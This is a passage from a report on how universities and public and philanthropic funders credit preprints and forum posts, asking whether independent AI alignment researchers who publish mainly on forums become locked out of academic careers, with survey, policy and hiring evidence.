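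Even so, clauses like these would shorten the route from independent safety research into academia. The researcher in the earlier example, with three posts and no papers, would still need to spend the 450 hours converting the posts, but could apply before all three papers were accepted. With one accepted paper and two preprints, they would look much like an ordinary applicant near the end of a doctorate. Forum posts do not fit even the more generous clauses, because LessWrong does not give them the DOI that San Francisco asked for.

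### Guidance on blogs

Academics have argued for 20 years about how to judge blogs. Podgor (2006), in *Blogs and the Promotion and Tenure Letter*, predicted that professors writing letters for tenure cases would soon receive a link to a blog instead of a packet of printed articles. She asked how law professors should evaluate a blog as referees, and several scholarly societies have since considered the same question.

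The American Anthropological Association (2017) gives the most detailed answer. Its guidelines list blogs among the forms of public scholarship that committees should consider. Its working group first examined the criteria of 26 US institutions. Fourteen gave some or great value to public scholarship, digital publications and writing without peer review, but the institutions made clear that none of this replaced monographs and peer-reviewed articles. The 26 were a convenience sample, so the true share across anthropology could be well below half. One undergraduate college called public anthropology important but placed it in a lower tier because such works "do not hold the same value as peer-reviewed scholarship".

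Some of the departments measured this work in ways that would suit a popular forum author. They considered unique page views, or set a minimum number of published words (for example, 25,000 for associate professor and 50,000 for full professor) that could include less traditional writing. There is good reason to doubt the word minimum, since an active LessWrong user can write 50,000 words in a year.

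Uncommon Ground's *What counts?* (2016), a post on an academic blog, describes three scales that a subcommittee of the American Sociological Association proposed in 2016 for committees assessing public communication. They are the type of content, such as explanatory journalism, opinion, or the application of research to a practical issue; rigour, including whether the piece had peer review or an editor; and public impact, such as the number of readers. Original research written for other researchers does not clearly fit any of these types of content. A committee using the scales would probably class an alignment post as opinion and rate it low on rigour because it had no editor.

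Philosophy departments' rules matter more to alignment theorists, some of whom could apply for jobs there. In 2017 the American Philosophical Association issued a statement encouraging universities to develop standards for evaluating and rewarding public philosophy in promotion, tenure and pay, which is quoted in Daily Nous' *How Should Departments Credit Faculty for Public Philosophy?* Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, drafted such a standard for his department and published it as *How to Count Public Philosophy in Faculty Evaluation Files* (2021).

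Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, philosophers at Vanderbilt University, opposed counting public writing toward promotion. According to Leiter Reports' *“Public philosophy” is not scholarship* (2021), they argued that colleagues would then have to assess its quality, yet most of it has never been peer reviewed and it often lacks the endorsement of the author's scholarly community. The objection applies with some force to forum posts. Expert commenters may have criticized a post fiercely, but they are alignment researchers, whom a philosophy department may not regard as the relevant community.

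Departments can arrange the missing review afterwards. The anthropologists suggested that committees commission peer reviews of individual works or of a whole portfolio, and Brandeis University's *Professional Guidelines for Evaluating Public and Digital Scholarship* recommends outside evaluators who know both the content and the form of the work. Rutgers University–Camden's guidance on publicly engaged scholarship accepts that letter writers from outside the usual academic pool may sometimes be better judges. If a computer science department took the same view, a senior researcher at an AI company or non-profit could explain why a series of posts mattered. That would help a forum author considerably, but a search committee with several hundred applications will rarely go to the trouble.

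### How far the written rules decide

The forum author in the lock-in argument is trying to get hired. Promotion criteria do not bind a search committee, but they still matter in hiring because a department has little reason to hire someone who would fail its tenure review six years later. However, a department can also hire on promise and expect the new professor to write the peer-reviewed papers after starting.

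Even for promotion, much of the decision may have no written basis. Alperin and colleagues obtained department-level documents from only 60 of their 129 universities. At each of the other 69, at least one professor told them that their department had none. Committees in those departments must rely on general university rules and their own judgement. Lists of acceptable work are often open-ended. Boise State University's business college, for example, introduced its list with "include (but are not limited to)", so a list like that does not ban preprints or blogs by leaving them out.

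Practice can also be stricter or more generous than the written rules. Rice and colleagues warn that "criteria and rules may be bent in everyday academic practice" and suggest surveys or interviews to find out how. A 2024 article on data and software in academic careers, excerpted in infoDOCKET's *Ten Simple Rules For Recognizing Data and Software Contributions* (2024), concludes that a committee's decision depends as much on its members' background and skill as on the guidelines. This probably helps a candidate with a machine learning preprint, since people in the department can read it and many have posted their own. A theoretical forum post is riskier, because the committee may include nobody who knows the subject or has ever used the site.

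## What public and philanthropic funders accept as a research record

A promotion committee that distrusts preprints can ignore them, but a funder can disqualify a whole application for mentioning them. The Australian Research Council (ARC), Australia's main public funder of research outside medicine, disqualified 32 applicants for this reason in 2021.

### The Australian ban

Until September 2020 the Australian Research Council (ARC) barred preprints only from the list of an applicant's own research outputs. It then extended the ban to the whole form: "Preprint publications should not be included in any part of the application form." Research Professional News reported that this sentence appeared in the guidance for the outputs list, while a separate open access policy defined preprints. Three applicants told the outlet that they had kept preprints off their lists. The ARC had excluded them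 for citing preprints in their project descriptions.

The ban disqualified 15 applicants for the Discovery Early Career Researcher Award and 17 for the mid-career Future Fellowships, according to Campus Morning Mail's *ARC drops pre-print ban for future awards*. The early-career award is worth a little over A$400,000 over three years, and a Future Fellowship about A$1 million over four. In Times Higher Education's *‘Heartbreak’ as research careers ruined by Australian rule tweak* (2021), an astronomer whose contract was about to end described the fellowship as her last chance to stay in research. She had cited papers posted to arXiv barely a month before the deadline, and said that leaving them out would have been plagiarism. Another applicant had cited two of their own preprints, both of which a journal had already accepted.

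All 32 applicants worked in physics or a neighbouring field. This was partly because physicists rely heavily on arXiv, but also because a single outside assessor had flagged every application, as Research Professional News' *Anger at the Australian Research Council is growing* reported. Sven Rogge, president of the Australian Institute of Physics, argued that biology applications would have been "equally invalid" if the council had checked consistently.

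Four learned societies jointly issued a letter of protest, signed by more than 50 senior academics. The signatories complained that nobody had consulted them about the change. The ARC's own advisory council had lapsed between early 2020 and November 2021. The National Health and Medical Research Council, which funds medical research, relaxed its rule on preprints on 23 August, according to Research Professional News' *Universities urge ARC to review preprints ban*. The ARC followed on 14 September, but only for future rounds.

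The 32 could still appeal, though their chances looked poor. The appeals committee could consider only whether the ARC had followed its own procedures, and it had upheld seven of 64 appeals in the two years to mid-2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Flawed preprints ban ‘not grounds for appeal’* (2021). Some applicants hoped to argue that "should not" is weaker than "must not". In December the committee upheld all 28 appeals and extended the ruling to the four people who had not appealed. Six of the 32 had ranked high enough for funding, and the ARC funded their projects for A$2.9 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian researchers win appeals over preprints ban* (2021). The other 26 could reapply, which mattered because the early-career award allows each person only two attempts.

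The final cost was far below the A$22 million that newspapers had mentioned in September. That figure is close to what all 32 grants would have cost together, and at the usual success rates most of them would have failed anyway. About 20 per cent of applicants win the early-career award and about 15 per cent win a Future Fellowship, so the expected number of winners in a group like this is

$$15 \times 0.20 + 17 \times 0.15 \approx 5.6$$

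Six of the 32 excluded proposals won funding after the appeal. Assessors had already scored them when the ARC excluded them, so the appeal revealed how they had ranked, and applicants who cited preprints did about as well as everyone else. The result also casts doubt on a report at the time that the ARC had checked only proposals it was about to fund, since nearly all 32 should then have won. But the group is small, and six out of 32 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 36 per cent. The applicants were also physicists with university backing and mostly ordinary publication records, so their results cannot show how an applicant with only preprints would have fared.

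The ban did some lasting damage. One of the 32 had left academia for a private-sector job by the end of November, despite offers of other academic work. Before the appeal was decided, they told Research Professional News that they would consider coming back if the ARC funded the project.

### Citing a preprint and getting credit for one

The ARC's ban treated two uses of preprints alike. Applicants should be able to cite preprints when they describe their project, because otherwise they must hide where an idea came from and assessors cannot tell whether the proposal is new. A funder has more reason to be cautious about letting applicants list their own preprints as evidence of what they have achieved. Matthew Bailes, a professor and former ARC fellow, understood that the ban was meant to stop people padding their lists with unpublished papers.

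For someone whose work is on the Alignment Forum, whether a funder gives credit for that work matters much more than whether it allows applicants to cite it. Before September 2020, the ARC's rule already allowed applicants to cite preprints but gave no credit for them. This had little effect on a physicist with a normal publication record, but it left someone with only preprints with nothing to list.

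In 2021 the ARC reversed its position and allowed applicants to include preprints anywhere, including in the list of outputs, leaving assessors to decide what they were worth. Lattanzio (2021) forwarded the council's full statement to fellow astronomers in *Adjustments to the ARC's position on preprints*. The ARC defined a preprint or "comparable resource" broadly, as a scholarly output that its authors upload to a recognised public archive or repository. Its examples include arXiv, the general-purpose repository Zenodo, and GitHub, where programmers share code.

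LessWrong is not among the examples, and an assessor might not accept a discussion site as an archive. But an author could upload a post to Zenodo as a PDF in a few minutes and receive the DOI that LessWrong does not provide. That takes far less time than the 150 hours it used to take to convert a post into a proper paper. The upload would only satisfy the rule, though, and an assessor would still be reading a blog post.

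The credit is also second-class. Under the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award Instructions to Applicants* for awards starting in 2026, applicants choose up to ten career-best outputs. Journal articles and refereed conference papers have their own headings, while preprints are labelled and listed under "additional research outputs". Applicants also get about 200 words to explain which kinds of output matter in their discipline, which an alignment theorist could use to explain why so much of the field's work appears on a forum.

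### Where the other public funders put preprints and posts

Most alignment researchers who seek public money will apply to other funders. In the United States these are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports much of academic computer science, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) brings together Britain's research councils. The European Research Council (ERC) makes large grants to individual scientists in any subject, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) is Germany's main funder of university research.

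| Funder | Where applicants can put a preprint | Where a forum post could go |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | A list of up to ten "products" | The same list, as an internet site |
| NIH | The products section of the CV | The same section, as an internet site |
| UKRI | A written account of past contributions | The same account, as an example |
| ERC | A list of up to ten research outputs | The same list, if the applicant thinks it relevant |
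| DFG | Category B, an optional list of up to ten items | Category B, which names blog contributions |

None of the five now bans preprints from an applicant's record, and none has a rule that clearly excludes forum posts. Cal Poly's *NSF CV Format* (2025) repeats the NSF's requirement that products be "citable and accessible". Applicants list five products closely related to the project and five others, which can include conference papers, websites, software and models. A forum post has a stable address, a date and a named author, and anybody can read it, so it meets the NSF's requirement.

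The NSF puts reviewed and unreviewed products in the same section of the CV, so a forum post can appear in the same list as a NeurIPS paper. According to NSF's *Documents Required for Senior/Key Personnel*, the CV helps the agency assess how well qualified someone is for the proposed work, which is a narrower question than whether they deserve tenure. The rules may soon change, since the agency proposed in July 2026 to rewrite its whole proposal guide, but the main changes described in Cobb (2026), *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, do not affect the product list.

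Since May 2017, the NIH's *Reporting Preprints and Other Interim Research Products* has let applicants cite preprints wherever they cite other research products. The agency calls them interim research products, meaning complete, public work that is not final. Scientists who want to claim one as a result of an NIH grant must state in the text that it has not been peer reviewed, acknowledge the funding and declare any competing interests. In January 2026 the agency moved to a common federal CV form, and the draft text on OMB.report has the same broad list of products as the NSF's. Few alignment projects suit a medical funder, but the NIH showed nine years ago that a very large and cautious agency could accept preprints.

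British applicants often have no publication list to fill in. UKRI uses a narrative CV in many of its competitions, and its *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)* presents this format as a way to show a wider range of skills and experience than a traditional academic CV. Applicants write under four headings, and the first covers new ideas, tools, methods and knowledge. Under that heading, an applicant could describe an argument they first made on the Alignment Forum and say who has built on it. This helps an author whose ideas spread, as Steven Byrnes's did, much more than one with many posts that nobody used.

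The Medical Research Council, which is part of UKRI, accepts preprints only if they have a DOI or another permanent identifier. Under UKRI guidance, its reviewers should consider the content of papers and disregard where they appeared. This is the most explicit instruction to reviewers among the five funders, though it is hard to know how many reviewers follow it.

The European Research Council lets applicants choose which research outputs to list. The template in *ERC Starting Grant 2027 Part B1* allows up to ten, and its examples include articles on preprint servers, software and "any other research outputs you deem relevant". Applicants can add a short explanation of each one. The record matters early, because in the first round the panel reads only a five-page project outline and up to four pages of CV and achievements. A theorist with ten forum posts could submit a valid application,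 but the panel would have little time to work out what the posts were.

The DFG is the only one of the five whose CV form mentions blogs, and it also separates formal publications from other work most sharply. Category A of DFG's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), which applicants must fill in, covers peer-reviewed articles and conference papers, chapters in edited volumes, and books. Category B is optional and covers everything else, including preprints, data, software and blog contributions. Someone who has published only on forums would leave the required category empty. Reviewers do not consider impact factors or similar metrics, which would presumably rule out karma as well.

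Under DFG's *FAQ*, applicants also may not list a manuscript as submitted or in review, or state that they have sent an existing preprint to a journal. The researcher from the earlier example, who converted three posts and had one paper accepted, could list the other two on a US academic CV as preprints under review at ICML. The German form would show one item in Category A and two in Category B, with no indication that those two might move to Category A within months.

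### Who may apply

The entry requirements exclude more forum authors than the publication lists do. The European Research Council's *ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026) requires applicants for its main grants for younger researchers to have defended a doctorate within a set period. For a Starting Grant, worth up to €1.5 million over five years, the defence must fall within the previous ten years. For a Consolidator Grant, worth up to €2 million, it must have taken place between five and 15 years earlier.

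The ERC extends these limits for parental leave, long illness, national service, clinical training and a few other circumstances, but not for time spent outside the university system. If the rules stay as they are, someone who defended a doctorate in June 2020 can apply for a Starting Grant up to the 2030 call, however many of those years they spent writing forum posts on a private grant. After that, they would have to compete for a Consolidator Grant against people who had been building academic careers for just as long. This is one of the few places where formal rules make leaving harder each year, as the lock-in argument claims.

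The Australian early-career award has a shorter limit, about five years after the doctorate. It allows extra time for non-research jobs, so a physicist who spent two years working in a bank could claim two more years. An alignment researcher who spent two years on a personal grant would find it hard to claim the extension, because that work was research.

Funders also set requirements for the employer. The NSF makes its awards to organisations and UKRI normally requires applicants to have a post at an eligible one, so an independent researcher generally cannot apply alone. The ERC is more flexible and allows any public or private legal entity established in the EU or an associated country, such as Britain, to host a grant. The host must sign a binding letter of support, and research organisations also need a gender equality plan. A safety non-profit in London or Berlin could meet these requirements.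 A researcher with a doctorate and a good enough record could then win public money without a university job, which is a wider way out than the lock-in argument describes.

### What AI safety funders ask for

Funders in the independent safety ecosystem care far less about the form of a research record. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes small grants, many of them to individuals, has asked applicants for a project description, a budget, some evidence of past work and references. It does not require a doctorate, a host institution or peer-reviewed papers.

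The fund has clearly counted forum posts as evidence. In 2019 it supported Alex Turner, then a doctoral student. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also runs LessWrong, explained the decision partly by citing Turner's posts there, including a long series of reviews of mathematics textbooks. University committee members are unlikely to know a candidate's posts that well. Habryka's two roles also meant that the same small group of people could influence both who was read and who was paid, the kind of gatekeeping that David Krueger worried about in 2023. Manifund, a newer platform, handles funding more openly by publishing applicants' proposals for donors to read and discuss.

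Coefficient Giving works on a much larger scale. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million. Applicants began with an expression of interest of at most 300 words, which leaves almost no room for a publication list. They could request anything from credits for running AI models to start-up money for a new organisation or a newly hired professor. The funder does sometimes seek academic judgement. In 2016 it commissioned outside reviews of papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before deciding on a grant, rather than waiting for a journal to accept them.

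The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, falls somewhere between the two systems. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million. The project's backers include UKRI, companies and philanthropists. Applicants compete on written proposals much as they would for a research council, but the institute also published the project's research agenda on the Alignment Forum. Its staff evidently expected good applicants to be reading the forum, and they would know what a well-regarded post there looked like. Even so, they may not have given a post as much weight as a paper when comparing applicants.

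These funders mainly want to know whether an applicant can do the proposed safety work in the next year or so. Recent posts are good evidence, since they are often closer to that work than a paper that took 18 months to appear. A reference from a respected alignment researcher also helps, because the staff probably know the researcher.

### How the two systems could produce lock-in

A researcher can behave sensibly every year and still end up with a record that only safety funders will accept. Suppose that turning a post into a paper costs *h* hours. The paper also improves the researcher's chances with their present funder, by an amount they would value at *s* hours of work. They put the chance that they will ever apply to a university or public funder at *p*, and in that case having the paper would be worth *V* hours to them. Writing it makes sense if

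$$s + pV > h$$

Suppose *h* is the old estimate of 150 hours, *s* is zero because the funder is equally happy with the post, and *p*, the chance of ever applying elsewhere, is 10 per cent. Writing the paper then makes sense only if it would be worth more than 1,500 hours in an academic application, or about ten months of full-time work. Most people would skip it. A year later they have more posts and still no papers, so an academic application looks less likely to succeed and they are less inclined to make one. If *p* falls to 5 per cent, the threshold doubles to 3,000 hours.

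The trap in this example comes from *s* being zero, not from anyone disliking academia or misjudging how long conversion takes, and funders can change *s*. If a paper improved the chance of renewal by an amount worth even 75 hours, the threshold at 10 per cent would fall from 1,500 hours to 750. Krueger's proposal that funders make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read would have this effect. Faster conversion would also help. If language models have cut the time to 50 hours, the threshold is 500 hours even with no help from the funder.

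The model leaves out, among other things, people who enjoy writing papers and those who want critics from outside the field. It also treats forum posts and papers as separate products, which seems too pessimistic given the rules, because preprints count in both systems. Safety funders read preprints as readily as posts, and all five public funders, along with the ARC, let applicants list them. A researcher who writes up their best work each year as a preprint therefore satisfies their current funder and starts a record that a public funder can recognise, without waiting for conference acceptance.

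Forum posts overlap less, because public funders mostly permit them but their reviewers may never have used LessWrong.

Forum authors may still lack a peer-reviewed paper, but the bar for a first public grant can be lower than they might fear. According to the University of Cambridge's *ERC Starting Grant*, applicants need to show potential for independence, for example through one major publication as main author or through publications without their doctoral supervisor. Independent alignment researchers nearly always write without their supervisors, so the second example would suit them if they published their work somewhere a panel would recognise.

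## What committee members say about preprints

Where the rules let applicants list preprints, evaluators still decide how much those preprints count. Researchers have surveyed academics about preprints many times, but mostly about reading and posting them. Few have asked evaluators how much credit they give preprints, and most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine.

### Evaluators in biomedicine

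The most direct evidence is an early 2025 survey of about 1,800 biomedical researchers in North America, reported in *Researchers' use and perceptions of preprints* (2026), which is itself a preprint. According to MiroMind's *How will preprints change citation and tenure decisions?*, a summary written by an AI research tool, more than 60 per cent of respondents involved in funding, hiring or tenure decisions gave more credit to peer-reviewed papers than to preprints, and fewer than 12 per cent gave both equal credit.

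The summary also gives separate figures for faculty job applications and tenure reviews, apparently from the same survey. In each case, 55 to 56 per cent of committee members gave preprints less credit, and 6 to 8 per cent gave them the same credit or more. More than a third gave some other answer, perhaps that they did not know. Because the figures are second-hand, small differences between them mean little, but in every case far more evaluators gave preprints less credit than gave them the same credit or more.

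"Less credit" could mean a slight discount or almost no credit, and the lock-in argument depends on which. A slight discount would hardly affect an applicant with one accepted paper and two preprints. If committees ignored preprints, they would credit the same applicant with only one publication.

Committees also decide together, so individual sceptics matter. Suppose each of five members independently has a 56 per cent chance of discounting preprints. The chance that at least one discounts them is 1 − 0.44⁵, or about 98 per cent, and a majority would discount them on about 61 per cent of committees. Colleagues in one department tend to think alike, so real committees probably divide more sharply into strict and lenient ones. That helps people who apply widely, because they need only one lenient committee.

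One evaluator explained the discount by saying that "nobody has time to read preprints from 30 candidates". The objection is to the workload, not the quality of preprints. The same lack of time makes search committees rely on journal and conference names.

Junior respondents were both more hopeful and more worried about preprints than senior ones. The odds that a junior researcher saw benefits for citations, collaborations and professional impact were about 1.9 times a senior researcher's. The odds that they thought preprints could harm tenure or promotion were about twice as high. For example, if 20 per cent of senior researchers saw a danger, twice the odds would mean that about 33 per cent of juniors did. Both beliefs could be right, because a preprint can find readers among specialists and still count for little with a committee that hasn't read it.

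Most junior researchers have never sat on a tenure committee, so their fear that committees disregard preprints is weaker evidence of what committees do than the evaluators' own answers. The fear might even protect some of them from lock-in, because it gives them a reason to submit work for peer review early. Researchers who hear only from safety funders may not have that reason.

### Researchers in general

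Other surveys covered researchers in general. Some respondents must have served on committees, but the teams did not analyse their answers separately. Ng, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *An International, Cross-Sectional Survey of Preprinting Attitudes Among Biomedical Researchers*, picked 400 medical journals at random and emailed 22,808 of their recent authors. Ni and Waltman, in *To Preprint or Not to Preprint*, invited about 124,000 authors from all disciplines and regions. Sevim, Karamese and Alparslan, in *Awareness, Experiences, and Attitudes Toward Preprints Among Medical Academics*, contacted all 1,529 academics at one medical school in Istanbul.

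| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Statement or question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, early 2023 | 730 (3.2%) | "Preprints aid researchers' careers with respect to hiring, promotion, and tenure" | 31% agreed, 33% were neutral, 36% disagreed |
| Ni and Waltman, 2022–23 | 3,506 (3.1%) | How beneficial preprints are for showing progress when applying for grants or jobs | About a fifth said "very beneficial" |
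| Sevim and colleagues, 2024 | 103 (6.7%) | "A study loses its value if it is published only as a preprint" | 39% agreed, 30% were neutral, 30% disagreed |

The even split in the biomedical survey is hard to interpret. Only 35 more people disagreed than agreed, a gap that could easily be chance even in a random sample. The wording also combines two opinions, because people who think preprints damage careers and people who think they make no difference should both disagree with the statement.

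Of the 197 respondents who left a written comment, 26 thought preprints were unnecessary, some because they saw no career benefit. One wrote that their institution did not consider preprints when evaluating scientists' output. Another 16 liked preprints because they let them show universities or funders their work without waiting for a journal.

The same respondents were wary of relying on preprints in their own work. About 65 per cent agreed that preprints should not be cited because results without peer review may lack credibility, though including a reason in the statement invites agreement. While 69 per cent had read or downloaded a preprint, only 25 per cent had cited one. An evaluator who reads preprints but won't cite them seems unlikely to treat one as equal to a journal article in an application.

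Ni and Waltman's figure of a fifth counts only respondents who chose the strongest answer, not those who found preprints "somewhat beneficial" for evaluation. By the same measure, about half of respondents found free access to preprints very beneficial, and nearly 45 per cent said the same of faster communication. Researchers evidently value preprints much more as a way to share work than as evidence for a grant or job application.

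About 97 per cent of the people approached in each of the two large surveys did not reply. Ni and Waltman suspect that this inflated support, because people who know and like preprints are more likely to finish a questionnaire about them. Some who declined wrote that they knew nothing about the subject. The *bioRxiv and medRxiv 2023 user survey* (2024), run for the two main preprint servers in biology and medicine, drew 7,135 replies but is more affected by this problem, because it was designed to find out how people use the servers.

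Both samples also skew towards senior researchers. More than half of Ni and Waltman's respondents had at least 15 years of research experience, and 62 per cent of the biomedical respondents called themselves senior researchers. Both teams list this as a limitation, but it is useful here because senior academics fill most hiring and tenure committees.

The Istanbul study has the smallest sample but the most relevant question. The other surveys treat a preprint mainly as an early version of a journal article, but some alignment researchers stop at the preprint. Sevim and colleagues asked whether a study loses its value if it stays a preprint. Of the 69 people whose answers the team broke down by age, 27 agreed that it does and 21 disagreed. Basic scientists were twice as likely to agree as clinicians (58 against 29 per cent), although the clinicians were more reluctant to post preprints themselves.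 Age made less difference, with 45 per cent of those over 40 agreeing and 35 per cent of the younger group.

These results come from a single medical school, where about a fifth of respondents had never heard of preprints and only about a third were full or associate professors. They can show that a preprint-only study divides opinion, but not how a committee in another country or field would vote.

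### Approval without equal credit

Search committees can view preprints favourably but still give them less weight than published papers. Sarvenaz Sarabipour, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, surveyed an online group for early-career researchers seeking faculty posts. She presented the results at a 2021 webinar covered in *Preprints in Academic Assessment* by DORA, which campaigns for universities to stop judging researchers by journal metrics. Of 317 respondents, 55 per cent had posted at least one preprint. Fifteen had served on faculty search committees, and ten of those said committees generally viewed preprints favourably, although published papers and journal metrics still carried more weight.

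Ten out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. These 15 were also probably friendlier to preprints than most committee members, since they belonged to a group in which most people had posted one. Sarabipour is an advocate too, and in *On the value of preprints* (Sarabipour, Debat and colleagues, 2019) she and other early-career scientists urged their peers to adopt preprints widely. Still, the second half of the finding is more believable because it goes against what an advocate would want to hear.

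*Credibility of preprints* (2020), a broader survey of 3,759 researchers by Soderberg and colleagues, also found mixed views. About 70 per cent viewed preprints favourably and 15 per cent opposed them, according to *The use and acceptability of preprints in health and social care settings*. If most academics approve of preprints while most evaluators discount them, many people must approve of preprints and still discount them when evaluating others.

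Academics' beliefs about each other may be part of the explanation. Meredith Niles, with several members of the team that collected the promotion documents, surveyed faculty at 55 US and Canadian institutions. Respondents said they chose journals mainly for their readership, but they thought their colleagues cared more about prestige and metrics. Tenured respondents, who are most likely to judge promotion cases, valued prestige less than untenured ones did. The survey was about journals, so it is only indirect evidence about preprints. But it suggests that a committee could be stricter than its members would be individually, if each applies the standard they think the others hold.

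### Machine learning and neighbouring fields

Biomedical attitudes may be a poor guide to a machine learning department. *Credibility of preprints* reports that scepticism is strongest where preprints are new, and 60 per cent of Ng and colleagues' respondents had never posted one. Ni and Waltman found adoption strongest in physics, astronomy, mathematics and computer science, according to *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour* (2025). A mistaken preprint in medicine can also affect how doctors treat patients, and 63 per cent of Ng and colleagues' respondents agreed that people could use preprints to spread misinformation. A flawed paper about the inner workings of a language model rarely has such consequences.

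Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people working on AI, human-computer interaction or both for *Everyone Else Does It*. Nine described preprinting as a norm in their community. One participant, who was about to start as an assistant professor, linked it to annual reviews and the tenure track, because a paper on arXiv starts collecting citations immediately. But another participant's former supervisor, in biotechnology, had forbidden them to post their master's thesis, and a third's previous adviser, who had a background in chemistry, saw little value in preprints.

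Only five of the 15 interviewees were professors, and the interviews were more about people's own habits than how they judge others. Some interviewees also named lack of recognition as a disadvantage of preprints, even though almost everyone in their field posts them.

Earlier surveys in computing suggest why. *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints* (Fraser, Mayr and Peters, 2022) describes one by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing, which had 623 respondents. Of those who had posted a preprint, 80 per cent wanted to publicise their work as soon as it was ready, and 70 per cent wanted to put a date on their ideas. Of those who had never posted one, 71 per cent saw no need because they intended to publish the paper anyway. Both groups seem to have regarded the reviewed paper as the main product.

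Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77 per cent of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in peer-reviewed venues. A committee that sees a three-year-old preprint with no conference attached may therefore suspect that reviewers rejected it, since an ordinary CV doesn't show whether the author ever submitted it. A recent preprint doesn't arouse this suspicion, which is another reason why a few months' delay in publication hurts much less than a habit of never submitting.

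The most encouraging example is an anecdote from physics. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, recalled in 2018 that a high-energy physics hiring committee he sat on had worked mainly from preprints, and that he barely remembered any discussion of journals. DORA published the remark in an article promoting preprints in hiring. It shows that a committee can assess unpublished work if its members are willing to read it. The remark doesn't establish whether the successful candidates also had journal articles, as most physicists applying for such posts would. For mathematics, the evidence covers only how common preprints are, not how committees weigh them.

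Economists read each other's working papers for years before journals publish them, but they still judge each other largely by where the papers are published. *The Emergence of Preprints* (2023), which compares researchers in richer and poorer countries, reports that most economists surveyed post some or all of their articles as preprints. In the study's focus groups, however, researchers described journal impact as essential for promotion, tenure and funding.

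Machine learning could be closer to either case. None of these studies measured how much credit computer science committee members give a preprint, so a forum author deciding whether a preprint is enough has to rely on evidence from other fields. The safest conclusion is that preprints hurt an application less in machine learning than in medicine, and that reviewed papers still matter in both.

Biomedical habits may soon change too. On 3 December 2026 the director of the NIH announced a forthcoming draft policy under which all NIH-supported researchers would share their results through preprint servers. If the NIH adopts it, American biomedical committees will see preprints from nearly every applicant. They would become more familiar with the format, but a preprint would no longer set an applicant apart, and committees could still rank people by their journals, as the example of economics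 suggests.

### Forum posts, and the experiment that would settle the matter

Nearly all of this evidence concerns preprints, so applying it to forum posts is an inference. Evaluators who discount a preprint because it lacks peer review would presumably discount a forum post at least as much. A preprint looks like an academic paper, has a skimmable abstract, and may later appear at a conference, while a forum post often has none of these advantages. If only 6 to 8 per cent of biomedical committee members give preprints equal credit, the share who would do so for forum posts is probably smaller.

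Familiarity could instead help a few applicants. If academics trust preprints more in fields that use them, a committee member who reads the Alignment Forum may judge a good post on its content. General surveys of academics would rarely include such people.

Self-reports are also a weak test of evaluators' behavior, even for preprints. People may overstate how carefully they read unpublished work, or give answers they think their university would approve of. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers would send evaluators three versions of a CV, identical except that the same work is listed as conference papers, preprints or forum posts, and ask each evaluator whether they would interview the candidate. Psychologists have used this method to study sex discrimination in academic hiring, but no well-known experiment has applied it to preprints or forum posts.

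To detect a fall in the interview rate from 40 to 30 per cent at the usual levels of statistical significance and power, the experiment would need about 350 evaluators per version, or just over 1,000 for all three. At the response rate Ng and colleagues achieved, the researchers would have to email more than 30,000 people, and there may not be that many machine learning professors.

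## What hiring data show about publication records and doctorates

Hiring records show whom committees chose, which can be compared with members' survey answers about what they reward. The most useful records for alignment researchers come from computer science, where several teams have matched professors' careers to databases of their papers.

### Where computer science departments placed their new professors

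Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, studied 2,659 professors who were working in 2011–12 at the 205 US and Canadian departments that award doctorates in computing. All of them had earned their doctorate at one of these departments and started their first assistant professorship at one between 1970 and 2011. They mainly wanted to know whether departments treated women differently, but their method also measures how much publications mattered.

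The researchers used DBLP, a public database of computing research, to count each professor's publications up to a year after their first appointment. Because subfields publish at different rates, they estimated each professor's mix of subfields from the words in their paper titles, then scored the professor's count against the norm for that mix.

They then simulated the job market one year at a time. In each year the simulation fills the openings one by one, usually starting with the most prestigious departments, and picks a candidate for each with a chance proportional to

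$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_6x_6)}}$$

Each *x* is a feature of the candidate and the opening, and each *w* is a weight that the team adjusted until the simulated appointments resembled the real ones. A department's prestige depended on how well it placed its own graduates at other prestigious departments. The team added the features one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduced the model's error most, and left gender until last.

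| Feature, in the order added | Contribution to the model |
|---|---|
| Gap in prestige between the doctoral and hiring departments | Largest |
| Publication score | Second largest |
| Prestige of the hiring department | Smaller, but significant |
| Any postdoctoral post | Not significant alone |
| Both departments in the same region | Small but significant in combination with a postdoctoral post |
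| Gender | Not significant |

The result for postdoctoral posts supports the lock-in argument. People who had held one had published more, and once the model included publications, the post itself added almost nothing. A few extra years of research apparently helped candidates mainly through the papers they wrote.

The team also calculated that a woman needed about one more paper, or roughly 10 per cent more, than an otherwise equivalent man to get the same placement, which implies that a typical new professor had about ten publications. The number is probably higher now, because publication rates rose throughout the 45 years covered by *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), a related study by the same group. DBLP missed almost half of the publications from the 1980s, so the older professors had written more than it lists.

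The study includes only people who got jobs, so its model explains which department hired someone but cannot estimate the chance of being hired at all. Its publication score also gives every DBLP entry equal weight, including workshop papers, which often have no peer review. The score therefore cannot show whether departments prefer reviewed papers or people who write a lot.

### Doctoral universities and co-authors

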